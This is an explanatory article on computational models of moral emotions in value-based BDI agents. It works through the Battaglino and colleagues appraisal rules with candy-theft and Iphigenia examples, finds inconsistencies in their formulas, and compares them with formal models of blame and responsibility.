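# How agents judge completed actions against their values, and the moral emotions that follow

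## What does it mean for an agent to judge an action after carrying it out?

Some programs that simulate people, such as characters in interactive stories and virtual companions, have an explicit set of values. After such a program acts, it can check the action against those values and enter a state that its designers name after a human emotion, such as pride, self-reproach, admiration or anger. This check is a post-execution appraisal, where "appraisal" is a term from psychology for evaluating a situation against a person's concerns. Before acting, some programs also run an anticipatory appraisal, which evaluates a plan by the emotions it would probably bring.

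*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013) gives the example of a stolen candy. Max wants a chocolate candy, and the only way to get one is to steal Mary's. He also values honesty, so he steals it only if his craving outweighs that value. If he does, in the model he feels joy because he got what he wanted, and self-reproach (which the paper sometimes calls shame) because he violated his own value. Mary judges the theft by her own values, which also include honesty, so she reproaches him. The theft also spoils the dinner she had hoped to eat with Max, and her reproach and disappointment together make her angry.

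Max may have foreseen his self-reproach, weighed it against the pleasure of the chocolate and decided that the theft was worth it. The violation still counts against him afterwards, so his self-reproach does not mean that he miscalculated.

### Where the two appraisals fall

Max is a BDI agent, a program built from beliefs, desires and intentions. Sánchez-López and Cerezo (2019), in *Designing emotional BDI agents*, trace this design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world and itself. Desires represent what motivates it, and intentions are the plans it has selected and committed to. The agent repeatedly perceives, deliberates, acts and monitors what happened.

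Battaglino and colleagues add values and emotions to this cycle. The agent first perceives its surroundings and updates its beliefs, then compares those beliefs with its values. Each value has violation conditions, the states of affairs that count as breaking it. When the agent believes that one of these holds, the value is "at stake", which can give the agent the moral goal of re-establishing it. Ordinary goals, such as eating a candy, become active in much the same way, when the agent's beliefs contain the conditions for adopting them.

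Next, the agent deliberates. It works out plans for its goals and, through anticipatory appraisal, estimates the emotions each plan would bring. Max expects joy and self-reproach from stealing the candy, and only joy from asking Mary for it, though asking is less likely to succeed. The agent picks the plan with the best emotional balance and starts to carry it out. Post-execution appraisal runs only after the agent has perceived the world again and updated its beliefs. It identifies what changed and what caused each change, then produces the emotions that fit.

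### From a situation to an emotion

Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation, so two people can feel opposite emotions about the same event. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, gives the example of the 2022 World Cup final, in which Argentina beat France on penalties. The players on the two sides had very different emotions about the result because they judged it against different desires.

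Most computational models of emotion come from this tradition, according to *Computational Models of Emotion*, a 2010 survey chapter by Marsella, Gratch and Petta. They break such models into components, two of which matter here. Appraisal derivation uses the agent's picture of its situation to compute appraisal variables, such as whether an outcome is desirable or whether someone is to blame. Affect derivation turns these variables into an emotion, usually by if-then rules and often with an intensity attached. For Max, the first step yields "desirable" because he has the candy and "blameworthy" because he violated his own value. The second step turns "desirable" into joy and "blameworthy, and done by me" into self-reproach.

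Programs differ most in the first step. In ALMA, a model from 2005, the developer writes down how a character should appraise particular acts, for instance that Valerie should find it undesirable if Sven attacks her. Marsella and colleagues contrast this with EMA, a model by two of them, which applies general rules to the agent's plans: an effect that threatens a plan for something the agent wants is undesirable, whatever the plan is about. They also point out that psychological theories often list blameworthiness as a variable without explaining how a person arrives at it, a gap that a programmer has to fill. Battaglino and colleagues wanted similarly general rules for moral judgement, so that a designer specifies a character's values and what violates them, and the program derives praise and blame from these.

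They took the variables and the emotions from the OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. OCC sorts emotions by what a person is reacting to. People are pleased or displeased with events according to their goals, and the appraisal variable is desirability. They approve or disapprove of actions according to their standards, and the variable is praiseworthiness or blameworthiness. They simply like or dislike objects, the third class. Sánchez-López and Cerezo say the theory is popular with agent builders because its tree structure is easy to program and it uses concepts that agent researchers already had. It remains a standard reference. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that act on people's behalf, credits OCC with giving computer science a structured way to evaluate events, agents and objects.

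Four emotions concern actions, and two questions separate them: who acted, and whether the action upheld or violated the appraising agent's values.

| | The agent's own action | Another agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds a value | Pride | Admiration |
| Violates a value | Self-reproach | Reproach |

An agent can appraise the same occurrence as both an event and an action. When Max steals Mary's candy, the event is that Max gains a candy and Mary loses one, and the action is Max's theft. OCC includes compound emotions for such cases. Mary's anger, for example, combines distress at losing the candy with reproach toward Max for taking it.

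### Goals, norms and values

EM, an early model by Scott Reilly and Joseph Bates, judged actions by goals alone, without values. It assigned credit or blame according to whether goals succeeded or failed. Battaglino and colleagues object that this approach cannot cover every moral evaluation of an action, and their own example supports them. Max achieved his goal by stealing, so a program that considered only that goal would not assign him blame.

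Some researchers have treated breaking a norm as failing a goal. If Max had a further goal of never stealing, breaking it would cause him distress, the emotion that follows a failed goal in OCC. He also feels distress in another of the paper's examples, when he has no money for a vanilla ice cream, so the program could not distinguish doing wrong from lacking money.

In OCC's terms, a goal is a state of affairs that a person wants to obtain, and a standard concerns what the person believes ought to be the case. Ortony now describes both as kinds of want. A person can work towards a goal, and it goes away once reached. Standards such as principles and norms are mostly dormant, and they persist after someone upholds or breaks them. Not all of them are moral in the strict sense. Ortony mentions fans who say that their team embarrassed them. They often mind the defeat less than the poor play,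 because they believe the team ought to have played better.

The 2013 model represents goals and values differently. A goal has success conditions, and the agent drops the goal when it believes they are met. A value has violation conditions but no condition that completes it, since Max cannot finish being honest. If he violates that value, he gains a moral goal of re-establishing honesty. He drops this goal once he has achieved it, but he keeps the value.

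A norm, such as not smoking in a bar, belongs to a group and usually to a setting. *Towards a computational model of social norms* observes that all cultures expect people to respond emotionally when someone keeps or breaks a norm. In *Telling the Difference Between Asking and Stealing*, Battaglino, Damiano and Dias (2014) distinguish their approach from earlier work on such norms. A value such as honesty belongs to an individual, applies in situations the designer didn't anticipate, and can rank high for one character and low for another. The distinction between norms and values isn't sharp, though. The 2013 version of their approach holds that an agent's values come mainly from its group or society, and it gives each value a number for how far society shares it. The 2014 version leaves that number out of its forecasts and keeps only the value's priority.

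### What execution adds to the forecast

Both appraisals use the same values, but the agent still needs the later one, most obviously because its forecast can be wrong. Before acting, the agent weights each expected emotion by the plan's chance of success. Afterwards, it knows whether it has the candy.

Battaglino and colleagues showed this in 2014, when they built the model into FAtiMA, an existing software architecture for emotional characters, and ran a version of the candy story. Mary has a candy she means to give to her friend Tom. Charlie and Boo are both very hungry, and each can either ask for it or steal it. Honesty is a high-priority value for Mary and Boo and a very low-priority one for Charlie. Boo's forecast favours asking, even though asking is less likely to work. When she asks, Mary says the candy is for Tom, and Boo feels distress, although her forecast had contained only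 joy. She feels no shame, because she violated none of her values. Charlie steals the candy and feels a great deal of joy and very little shame. Mary, who can no longer give Tom his present, feels strong anger, which triggers her tendency to yell at Charlie.

The run is good evidence that the rules work in software and that changing a character's values changes both the choice and the emotion that follows. But the designers chose the characters' priorities and the plans' chances of success, so the run provides no evidence about how real people would react.

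Side effects are another reason. In the 2013 model, an agent is responsible for the unwanted effects of its action as well as the intended ones, so it appraises whole plans and not just their goals. But to save computation, it only partly works out its plans before acting and may leave some steps abstract until it reaches them, so it can fail to foresee a violation of its values in one of those steps. The consequences can also depend on how other people respond. In one example from Battaglino and colleagues, Max wants to have dinner with Mary, but she refuses after he steals the candy. In the model, he feels remorse, which combines self-reproach for the theft with distress about the dinner.

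Anticipatory appraisal covers the agent's own plans and produces joy, distress, pride and self-reproach. Admiration and reproach respond to another agent's action, so an agent can feel them only after the other has acted. For example, when Max stops a robber who is attacking an old lady, Mary admires him, judging his action by her own standard of honesty.

In post-execution appraisal, the agent still judges what it believes happened, and that belief may be false. Ortony describes a young man who is proud of having saved a child from drowning and then learns that the child was never in danger. His appraisal loses its basis, and his pride can end abruptly. An agent like Max can make the same mistake, because its emotions also depend on its beliefs.

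Designers can choose whether an agent uses one process or two to judge an action before and after carrying it out. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, argue for a single automatic appraisal process that operates on a person's interpretation of the situation. On their account, the process could stay the same after an action while the interpretation changed. The 2013 model has separate phases for before and after the action, with a wider range of emotions in the later one.

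### Whether anything is felt

Battaglino and colleagues write that their agents feel shame or pride, and at one point they put the verb in quotation marks. The program represents each emotion as a record with four entries: its type, a number for its intensity, the goal or value it arose from, and the agent it is directed at.

Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) write in *Computational Modeling of Emotion* that designers can reasonably say an artificial agent "has" an emotion if one of its internal states plays a causal role in the program similar to the emotion's role in a person. They don't claim that existing agents consciously experience their emotions.

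Ortony, whose theory supplies the categories for many of these programs, uses the word "emotion" more narrowly. He holds that an emotion is by definition a conscious experience and that only things with minds can have one. By his criterion, Max's self-reproach is an emotion only if Max is aware of it. This disagreement is about what to call an emotion, and it doesn't affect how the rules of the 2013 model work. They take a change in the agent's beliefs and return a record, without specifying whether any feeling goes with it.

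## How does a value-based agent turn a finished action into an emotion?

The 2013 model has ten rules that turn the changes in an agent's beliefs after an action into emotions, and it contains no list of good and bad deeds.

### Values, goals and changes of belief

A value consists of two numbers and a set of violation conditions. The first number, r, is the priority the value has for the agent, and the second, d, is the degree to which the agent's society shares it. Both range from −1 to 1. One violation condition for Max's honesty might be that he has taken something from someone without permission. The program keeps a list of the values at stake, and a value goes on it whatever its r and d, even if Max hardly cares about it. The two numbers affect his choice of plan and the program's calculation of how strong his emotions are.

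Battaglino and colleagues don't explain what a negative d or r would mean. A negative d could describe a value that the people around the agent look down on, such as honesty in a gang of thieves. A negative r is harder to interpret, because under the formulas the agent could then receive a reward for violating its own value.

Besides adoption and success conditions, a goal has failure conditions, under which the agent drops it as impossible. These conditions all belong to the goal, not to any particular plan, so a plan can fail while the goal survives. If Mary refuses to give Max her candy, he can look for another way to get one. He gives up only when he believes that the goal's failure condition holds, for example because Mary has eaten the candy herself. In the model, wanting a candy is an individual goal, distinct from moral goals, which always have the form "re-establish this value".

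The agent keeps a set of pairs, each containing a change in its beliefs and the action that caused it. Only changes that add or remove a condition of a goal or a value matter. When Max steals the candy, the program records that a violation condition of honesty now holds and that his own action is the cause. When he eats it, the program records that his goal's success condition holds. *Agents with a Moral Dimension* (Battaglino, 2013) explains that the agent carries out one action of its plan and then monitors the world to make the appraisal. If stealing and eating are separate actions, Max therefore feels self-reproach as soon as he takes the candy, and joy only once he eats it.

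If the agent doesn't know what caused a change, the pair has no action in it. Suppose Mary finds her candy gone and doesn't know who took it. She can feel distress, which doesn't depend on who acted, but not reproach, which must be directed at someone. The rules respond to new violations and have no step for a culprit discovered later. If Mary learned the next day that Max took the candy, she would already believe it was missing, so a programmer would have to add something to make her reproach him then.

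### The ten rules

Six rules produce simple emotions, and four more combine these into compound emotions. In the table, E measures the effort of the agent's plan, and "importance" is a number for how much a goal matters to the agent. A value is "restored" when it was at stake and no longer is.

| Emotion | What has changed | Whose action | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | An individual goal succeeded | Anyone's | importance of the goal × E |
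| Distress | An individual goal failed | Anyone's | importance of the goal × E |
| Pride | A value is restored | The agent's own | (r + importance of the moral goal + d) × E |
| Self-reproach | A value is violated | The agent's own | (r + importance of the moral goal + d) × E |
| Admiration | A value is restored | Another agent's | r + importance of the moral goal |
| Reproach | A value is violated | Another agent's | r + importance of the moral goal |
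| Gratification | A goal succeeded and a value is restored | The agent's own | joy + pride |
| Gratitude | A goal succeeded and a value is restored | Another agent's | joy + admiration |
| Remorse | A goal failed and a value is violated | The agent's own | self-reproach + distress |
| Anger | A goal failed and a value is violated | Another agent's | reproach + distress |

Battaglino and colleagues illustrate five of the ten rules with a robber whom Max and Mary meet on a walk in Central Park. The robber tries to steal an old lady's necklace, which puts honesty at stake, and she reproaches him. Max holds the robber down and is proud of having restored honesty, and Mary admires him for it. The old lady feels gratitude towards Max, which combines joy at keeping her necklace with admiration for what he did. When Max then stops the robber from taking his own wallet, he feels gratification, because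 the same action restored a value and saved his money.

A successful theft has no compound of its own, and the model leaves Max's joy and self-reproach as two separate emotions.

The shared degree d enters the formula only when agents judge themselves. Battaglino and colleagues treat it as a measure of the admiration or reproach the agent receives from others. When Mary judges Max, the strength of her emotion depends on how much she herself cares about honesty.

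Using effort to calculate an emotion's intensity causes problems when somebody else does the work. Joy arises no matter who brought about the success, but its intensity is the goal's importance multiplied by the effort a plan takes. If Mary gave Max a candy he hadn't asked for, he would have no plan, and if the program set the effort at zero, his joy would also be zero. The old lady's gratitude has the same problem, since Max made the effort and she made none. Battaglino and colleagues don't discuss such windfalls.

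The paper notes a limit in how its model handles distress. The model can't distinguish a goal that has really failed from one the agent didn't achieve because of an accident or because it overestimated its abilities. Intuitively, according to the paper, this difference has to do with frustration and responsibility.

### The forecast

Before acting, the agent estimates four of these emotions for each plan. A planner works out P, the plan's probability of success, from the possible effects of each action and how likely they are. The cost E comes from the costs of the actions. In the simplest case it is just the number of actions, according to Battaglino and Damiano (2014), in *A Character Model with Moral Emotions*. The formulas are:

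- expected joy = P × (importance of the individual goals the plan achieves) ÷ E
- expected distress = P × (importance of the individual goals the plan makes impossible) ÷ E
- expected pride = P × (r + d for each value the plan restores) ÷ E
- expected self-reproach = P × (r + d for each value the plan violates) ÷ E

The agent calculates a plan's utility by subtracting distress and self-reproach from joy and pride. It compares every plan for every goal and picks the one with the highest utility.

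The example of Max and the candy shows how the two sets of formulas work together. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Battaglino and colleagues. Eating the candy has an importance of 0.9. Max doesn't care much about honesty, so r is 0.2 and d is 0.1. Stealing is certain to work but takes some effort. Asking is easy, but Mary will probably refuse.

| | Stealing | Asking |
|---|---|---|
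| Probability of success (P) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cost (E) | 2 | 1 |
| Expected joy | 1 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45 | 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.18 |
| Expected self-reproach | 1 × (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.15 | 0 |
| Utility | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.18 |

Max steals the candy. With these numbers, he would have asked for it only if r and d had added up to more than 0.54.

Afterwards, the program calculates what he feels. His joy is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Self-reproach also depends on the importance of the moral goal of re-establishing honesty, which we can set at 0.2, so his self-reproach is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 2 = 1.0.

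Max's forecast had joy outweighing self-reproach by 3 to 1, but after the theft the ratio was only 1.8 to 1. The difference comes entirely from the importance of the moral goal, which the forecast leaves out. The plan succeeded just as Max expected, and effort scales both emotions equally, so neither the outcome nor the effort changed the ratio. Because of this omission, an agent with these formulas will underestimate its self-reproach relative to its joy whenever the moral goal has any importance. If Max's forecast had included that importance, the utility of stealing would have been 0.20, barely better than asking.

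Battaglino and colleagues may not have intended this. Their table uses the moral goal's importance to calculate self-reproach, but their written description of the emotion includes only the value's priority, the effort and the shared degree. By that description, Max's self-reproach would be (0.2 + 0.1) × 2 = 0.6, and the ratio would stay at 3 to 1.

### Why effort counts twice

A higher cost lowers the joy an agent expects before an action but raises the joy it feels afterwards. If the cost of stealing had been 3 instead of 2, Max would still have stolen the candy, but his expected joy would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.30, and the joy he felt afterwards would have risen from 1.8 to 2.7.

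One could defend treating effort differently before and after an action, because effort is a reason against a plan beforehand, and people may value a thing more after working hard for it. Battaglino and colleagues don't make that argument. In the background section of their paper, effort only reduces the intensity of emotions about goals, which fits the forecast but contradicts the rules for emotions after the action.

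The multiplication is probably deliberate, because it appears again in later descriptions of the model, though these differ on which emotions it affects. In 2014, Battaglino and Damiano multiplied by effort only for emotions about goals, and derived the strength of moral emotions from the importance of the values. *Modeling Emotion Understanding in Stories*, by Ceccaldi, Battaglino and colleagues, gives a single multiplicative relationship between importance, effort and the plan's probability of success for emotions in general.

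It is fairly settled which emotion the model should produce after an action, but not how strong that emotion should be. Battaglino and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that they still had to test their formulas against human behaviour. Battaglino and Damiano compared the model with people's expectations a year later, but they set every plan's cost and success probability to 1, so we can't tell from their results whether effort should multiply the emotion's strength, divide it or do neither.

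### Where the rules and the text disagree

In the table printed by Battaglino and colleagues, remorse arises when the agent *achieves* a goal and violates a value, but in their text it arises when the goal fails. The text must be right, because the intensity of remorse includes distress, which comes only from a failed goal. Both later descriptions also define remorse as distress plus self-reproach. By the printed table, Max would feel remorse after every successful theft, even though there would be no failed goal to cause distress. Battaglino and colleagues' own manuscript has the same wording, so the publisher didn't introduce the error. The text also has a smaller error, in that it classifies remorse as an emotion directed at someone else, although the agent's own action caused it.

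The paper's example of remorse, in which Max loses the dinner by stealing the candy, is also harder for the program than it looks, because Mary's refusal is what directly ruins the dinner. The program has to trace her refusal back to the theft and record the lost dinner as an effect of Max's action before the remorse rule can apply. The paper doesn't describe how it would do this.

The treatment of pride is a more serious problem because the definition of a praiseworthy action and the rule for pride can give opposite results. Battaglino and colleagues define an action as praiseworthy if its motive is to re-establish a value that the judging agent also holds. They define an action as blameworthy if it violates a value, whatever its motive. But their rule for pride, like their definition of blame, depends only on effects. It applies when the agent's own action has removed a violation condition.

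Suppose Max trips over his shoelaces and accidentally knocks the robber down. Under the rule he feels proud, though by the definition he did nothing praiseworthy. If he instead tries to stop the robber for the sake of honesty and the robber gets away, his action is praiseworthy, but under the rule he feels no pride. The wallet example raises the same doubt, since Max may have cared only about his money. By the definition, Mary should admire Max only if she can attribute the right motive to him, but the rule for admiration doesn't require this.

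The definition by motive is older and was already part of a model that Battaglino and Damiano published in 2012. In her doctoral paper, Battaglino defined a right moral action purely by its effect, as one that re-establishes a value at stake, and the 2014 version derives praise in the same way. This makes the program simpler because it doesn't have to infer why anyone acted, but the agent also credits itself when it re-establishes a value by luck.

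In the text of the 2013 paper, pride follows when the agent removes *a* violation condition, but a value can have several. If the robber has taken both a necklace and a wallet, returning one of them removes a condition while honesty remains violated. The table avoids this problem by requiring the value to be "balanced". Ceccaldi and colleagues state explicitly that a value returns to balance only when none of its violation conditions holds.

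Even with these repairs, an agent can't be proud of keeping a value safe, because pride requires a value that was already at stake. If Max resists the temptation to steal the candy and asks for it instead, honesty was never at stake, so he gets no pride, either in the forecast or afterwards. But if he steals the candy and later makes up for it, he restores honesty by his own action and the program makes him proud. An agent would therefore never be proud if neither it nor anyone else ever did anything wrong.

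People don't seem to see pride this way. In the 2014 comparison, which involved 42 people, 26% chose pride in a scenario where the model produced none. Some explained that the character had stayed loyal or done the right thing. Battaglino and Damiano found this reasonable and proposed extending the model to distinguish restoring a value from preserving one under threat.

### What carries over to the next decision

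Max's self-reproach of 1.0 has no influence on what he does next, because only the emotions he expects guide his decisions. The formulas for choosing a plan contain the importance of goals, the priority and shared degree of values, and the cost and probability of plans, but not the intensity of the agent's current emotions. If a programmer changed Max's self-reproach from 1.0 to 100 after the theft, he would make the same choices.

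In their manuscript, Battaglino and colleagues did not model how emotions affect behaviour and thinking, but left this for future work. Their model also had no lasting mood and no function to make emotions fade. In *Coping with Moral Emotions*, Battaglino and Damiano (2015) later sketched rules by which an agent's emotions change its goals and values.

In the 2013 model, a past violation instead affects the next decision by creating a moral goal to re-establish the violated value. Max believes that he has violated honesty, so he has the goal of restoring it, which competes with his other goals in the usual way. Suppose he could restore honesty by buying Mary a new candy, which is certain to work and costs 1. His expected pride would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If he also wants a vanilla ice cream, with an importance of 0.5 and the same probability and cost, he gets the ice cream first. Honesty remains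 at stake, so he can return to the moral goal afterwards, but a new desire could delay it again.

If Max's r and d added up to 0.7, he would make amends before buying ice cream, but he would also have asked for the candy in the first place. In this example, the agents most willing to repair a violation are mostly those who wouldn't have committed it.

Whether the agent can repair a violation depends on how the designer writes the violation condition. If honesty is violated as long as Mary has no candy because of Max, giving her a new one restores it. If the condition is that Max has stolen something, nothing he does can make it false, and honesty stays at stake unless he forgets the theft. Moral goals can fail like other goals, so the agent may eventually drop an impossible one. It won't feel distress, because distress follows only from the failure of individual goals. If Max offers Mary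 a new candy and she throws it away, he has no emotion about his failed attempt to make amends.

One advantage of the route through beliefs is that the moral goal doesn't depend on the agent's own guilt, since anyone's action can put a value at stake. The same mechanism makes Max want to compensate Mary and to stop the robber. But this also means the model can't explain why people often feel a special obligation to put right what they themselves did. Two agents with the same values would have the same moral goal after the theft, even if only one of them was the thief.

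### When every option violates a value

In a moral dilemma, every option violates at least one of the agent's values. The earlier model was built around such cases. Battaglino and Damiano's 2012 paper, *Emotional appraisal of moral dilemma in characters*, applied it to Euripides' tragedy *Iphigenia in Aulis*. Agamemnon's fleet needs wind to sail to Troy, and a seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to get it. His love of his country has a priority of 0.8, and his daughter's life has a priority of 0.9. Each of his plans restores one of these values and violates the other.

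The 2012 formulas differ from the 2013 ones in two ways. First, the 2012 formulas multiply expected pride and shame by the number of steps in the plan, whereas the 2013 formulas divide them by the plan's cost. Second, the 2012 agent expects less shame if it can probably restore the violated value afterwards. In a dilemma it can't, because carrying out one plan makes the other impossible, so the program counts the shame in full. The 2013 formulas have no term for restoring a value, so Max expects the same self-reproach whether or not he could easily make up for the theft.

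In the 2012 model, a value is also at stake when the agent only expects a violation. Iphigenia is still alive, but her father expects to feel pride from saving her. This is close to what the people in the 2014 comparison had in mind, but the 2013 version left it out by using only the agent's beliefs about what has already happened.

Each plan has two steps and a success probability of 0.5, so these numbers cancel out. If Agamemnon considers only his own priorities, sacrificing Iphigenia has a utility of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and saving her has 0.1. He then considers that Menelaus, Ulysses and the fleet share his love of country. The program weights each of them by the strength of Agamemnon's relationship with them, which raises the priority of the country to 2.24. The sacrifice now has a utility of 1.34 (Battaglino and Damiano print 1.24, a subtraction error) and saving her has −1.34, so he writes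 to tell Iphigenia to come.

Battaglino and Damiano say that Agamemnon then feels remorse and writes a second letter telling her to stay away, as he does in the play. But remorse doesn't appear in the calculation. Following the plot, they removed the shared values from his beliefs after the first letter. That left only his own priorities, and because the sacrifice was now 90% likely to succeed, its utility was −0.18, against 0.1 for saving her. If the shared values had remained, the sacrifice would have scored about 2.4 and he would have gone through with it. He changes his mind because his beliefs about other people change, and his remorse, like Max's self-reproach, doesn't affect his choice.

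The 2013 agent handles dilemmas without explicitly detecting them. Battaglino explains that each plan's utility already includes the conflict as positive and negative contributions, so the agent picks the plan with the highest total. She planned to bring explicit detection back, but warned that comparing plans for conflicts takes a lot of computation.

In a scenario from 2014, for example, Wallace's cousin Charlie wants the key to their uncle's rose nursery so that he can take a rose for his girlfriend. Giving him the key violates honesty, which has a priority of 7.0 on the larger scale used in that version of the model, while refusing violates loyalty to Charlie, which has a priority of 8.5. Both choices would make Wallace ashamed, so he hands over the key because this brings less shame. When he later appraises the action, he is still ashamed of deceiving his uncle, even though it was his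 best option according to the model.

Such cases reveal a flaw in the forecast. All four formulas divide by the plan's cost, so a higher cost moves the plan's utility closer to zero. This makes a plan with a positive total less attractive, as expected, but it makes a plan with a negative total more attractive. With a cost of 1 for both plans, and leaving out the shared degree, Wallace's utilities are −7.0 for giving Charlie the key and −8.5 for refusing. If refusing cost 2, its utility would be −4.25, and Wallace would refuse simply because that took more effort. The scenario avoids this only because Battaglino and Damiano gave both plans the same cost. Subtracting the cost instead of dividing by it would solve the problem.

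The procedure for choosing a plan has a related gap. Battaglino and colleagues write that if stealing is the only way to get a candy and honesty matters more to Max than his craving, he will drop the goal. But their algorithm starts from the lowest possible utility and keeps any plan that beats it. If r were 0.8 and d were 0.4, stealing would have a utility of (0.9 − 1.2) ÷ 2 = −0.15, and with no other plan available the algorithm would still select it. To drop the goal, Max needs the option of doing nothing. Another of the 2014 scenarios includes such an option. Tom, a bullied schoolboy, can humiliate the classmate who spread lies about him or let the matter go, and letting it go affects none of his goals or values. A similar plan for Max would have a utility of zero, so he would choose it over stealing.

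## How does the agent decide who is to blame or to praise?

Under Battaglino and colleagues' definitions, Max's motive matters for praise but not for blame. There is a case for this asymmetry, since Mary could still reproach Max for stealing the candy even if he did it to cheer up a sick friend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build a similar asymmetry into a mathematical theory. They observe that people don't usually praise someone for an unintended good outcome, but may well blame him for an unintended bad one.

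Recent experiments suggest the opposite. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, gave 623 people stories in which a character either did or didn't mean harm, and harm either did or didn't follow. Participants' ratings of the character's intention predicted their blame much better than their ratings of the harm did (standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26). In a parallel experiment on helping, with 628 people, outcomes mattered more than intentions for praise. Such coefficients depend partly on how sharply the stories vary each factor, so they don't show that people always weigh intentions and outcomes in these proportions. But the results are hard to reconcile with a definition that ignores motives for blame and requires them for praise.

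### Accidents, threats and lucky rescues

Suppose Max picks up Mary's candy because it looks like his own, and she points out the mistake at once. He has taken her candy without permission, so the program gives him the same self-reproach, and Mary the same reproach toward him, as if he had stolen it on purpose. People judge accidents and deliberate acts very differently. Young and Saxe (2011) describe a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, but they think a hunter who aims at his partner deserves punishment.

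Threats lead to a similar error. If the robber from Central Park forces Max at knifepoint to take the candy, Max's action is still the one that violates honesty, so Mary reproaches Max. She won't reproach the robber for the loss of her candy unless the program traces the theft back to his threat.

The definition works better for praise than the program's rules, which make Max proud even of an accidental rescue. But applying the definition requires knowing why someone acted, and Battaglino and colleagues don't provide a procedure for working this out.

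### Inferring responsibility from words and actions

*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) presents a model of how an agent can decide who is responsible for an outcome. Gratch also co-developed the appraisal model EMA. Mao and Gratch's model draws on attribution theory, which studies how people explain each other's behaviour. In this theory, people identify who is responsible by considering who caused the outcome and whether anyone forced them to. How responsible that person is depends on whether they intended the outcome and could foresee it.

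The program can't observe intentions or knowledge directly, so it infers them from what people say and do. Its rules include the following:

- If one person tells another something, both of them now know it.
- If a superior gives an order, he intends the action, and his subordinate has an obligation to carry it out.
- If the subordinate accepts an order without having shown any wish to do so, this is evidence of coercion. If he objected first, the evidence is stronger.
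- If someone intends a plan, he intends its goal and the steps that lead to it, but not its side effects.
- If someone has to obey but can choose how, he is coerced only into the effects that all his options share.

Mao and Gratch demonstrate these rules with a military training simulation. A lieutenant, played by a human trainee, orders his sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant objects that this would split their forces and proposes sending one squad instead. The lieutenant repeats the order, and the sergeant passes it on to a squad leader called Lopez, who carries it out.

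To decide who is responsible for splitting the unit, the program starts with Lopez, whose action caused the split. The sergeant coerced Lopez, so responsibility moves up to the sergeant, and then to the lieutenant, who coerced the sergeant. Nobody coerced the lieutenant, so the search stops there. He knew that sending two squads would split the unit, and he insisted on it when he had another option. The program therefore infers that he intended the split and assigns him a high degree of responsibility.

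This last inference is questionable, because the lieutenant may have wanted to give the other unit more help. If the program's description of the two options doesn't include "more help", the split can be the only difference between them, and the program then treats the split as what he wanted.

The degree of responsibility is high if the person intended the outcome, low if he didn't, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The program calculates the strength of the credit or blame by multiplying this degree by how good or bad the outcome was. An unsuccessful attempt counts almost as much as a successful one.

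### How the program's judgments compared with people's

Mao and Gratch tested the rules on 48 students and staff at the University of Southern California. Each participant read two or four versions of a story about a company whose new program harms the environment, and rated how much blame the chairman and the vice president deserved, from 1 to 6. Thirty people answered the questions about each version.

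| Version of the story | Blame for the chairman | Blame for the vice president | Whom the program blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expected the harm | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president |
| The chairman knew of the harm and ordered the program for profit | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman |
| The vice president first proposed a harmless alternative | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman |
| The vice president could choose between two programs | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president |

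In every version, the program blamed the person the participants blamed more. Its answers about what the characters knew, intended and had to do also agreed well with theirs, with an average kappa of 0.732 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The participants marked the lines of the story on which they based each answer, and the program's rules matched these choices with an average accuracy of 0.85.

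The program's rules don't match the amount of blame that participants assigned. In the second version, the chairman cares only about profit, so the program classifies the harm as an unintended side effect. Under its rules, he should have the same low degree of responsibility as the vice president in the first version, who didn't know about the harm. Participants gave him 5.63 out of 6 and the vice president 3.73. Attribution theory treats foresight as a separate factor, but the program uses it only as evidence about intention.

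A newer labelling scheme deals with foresight more directly. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of large language models, annotators rate a character's responsibility for a bad outcome as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They consider whether the character contributed to the outcome, could have acted otherwise, had relevant knowledge or control, and had a relevant role or duty. "Medium" is for someone who contributed substantially but had limited knowledge or control, or a constraining role. The chairman would probably get "high", because he knew about the harm and was free to prevent it.

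In a second experiment by Mao and Gratch, 27 people read about ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. Nineteen participants blamed all ten marksmen, and three blamed only the one whose bullets killed the prisoner. The program also blamed all ten, because the other nine had tried to kill the prisoner and failed. When a commander ordered the shooting, most participants blamed only him, as the program did. But when the marksmen could choose between live bullets and blanks, some participants blamed only those who chose bullets, as the program did, and others blamed the commander as well.

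These results are encouraging, but the samples were small. Mao and Gratch also wrote the versions of the company story using their own rules as a guide, so the stories contain the kind of evidence the program can use, which everyday situations often lack.

### Blame as a matter of degree

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate blame by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done instead. If the agent did a and could have done a′, its degree of blameworthiness for a harm, relative to a′, is:

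(probability of harm with a − probability of harm with a′) × (N − extra cost of a′) ÷ N

If a′ would have made the harm more likely, the first factor is zero. If a′ would have cost less than a, its extra cost counts as zero. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less an alternative's extra cost reduces the blame. When there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest result among them.

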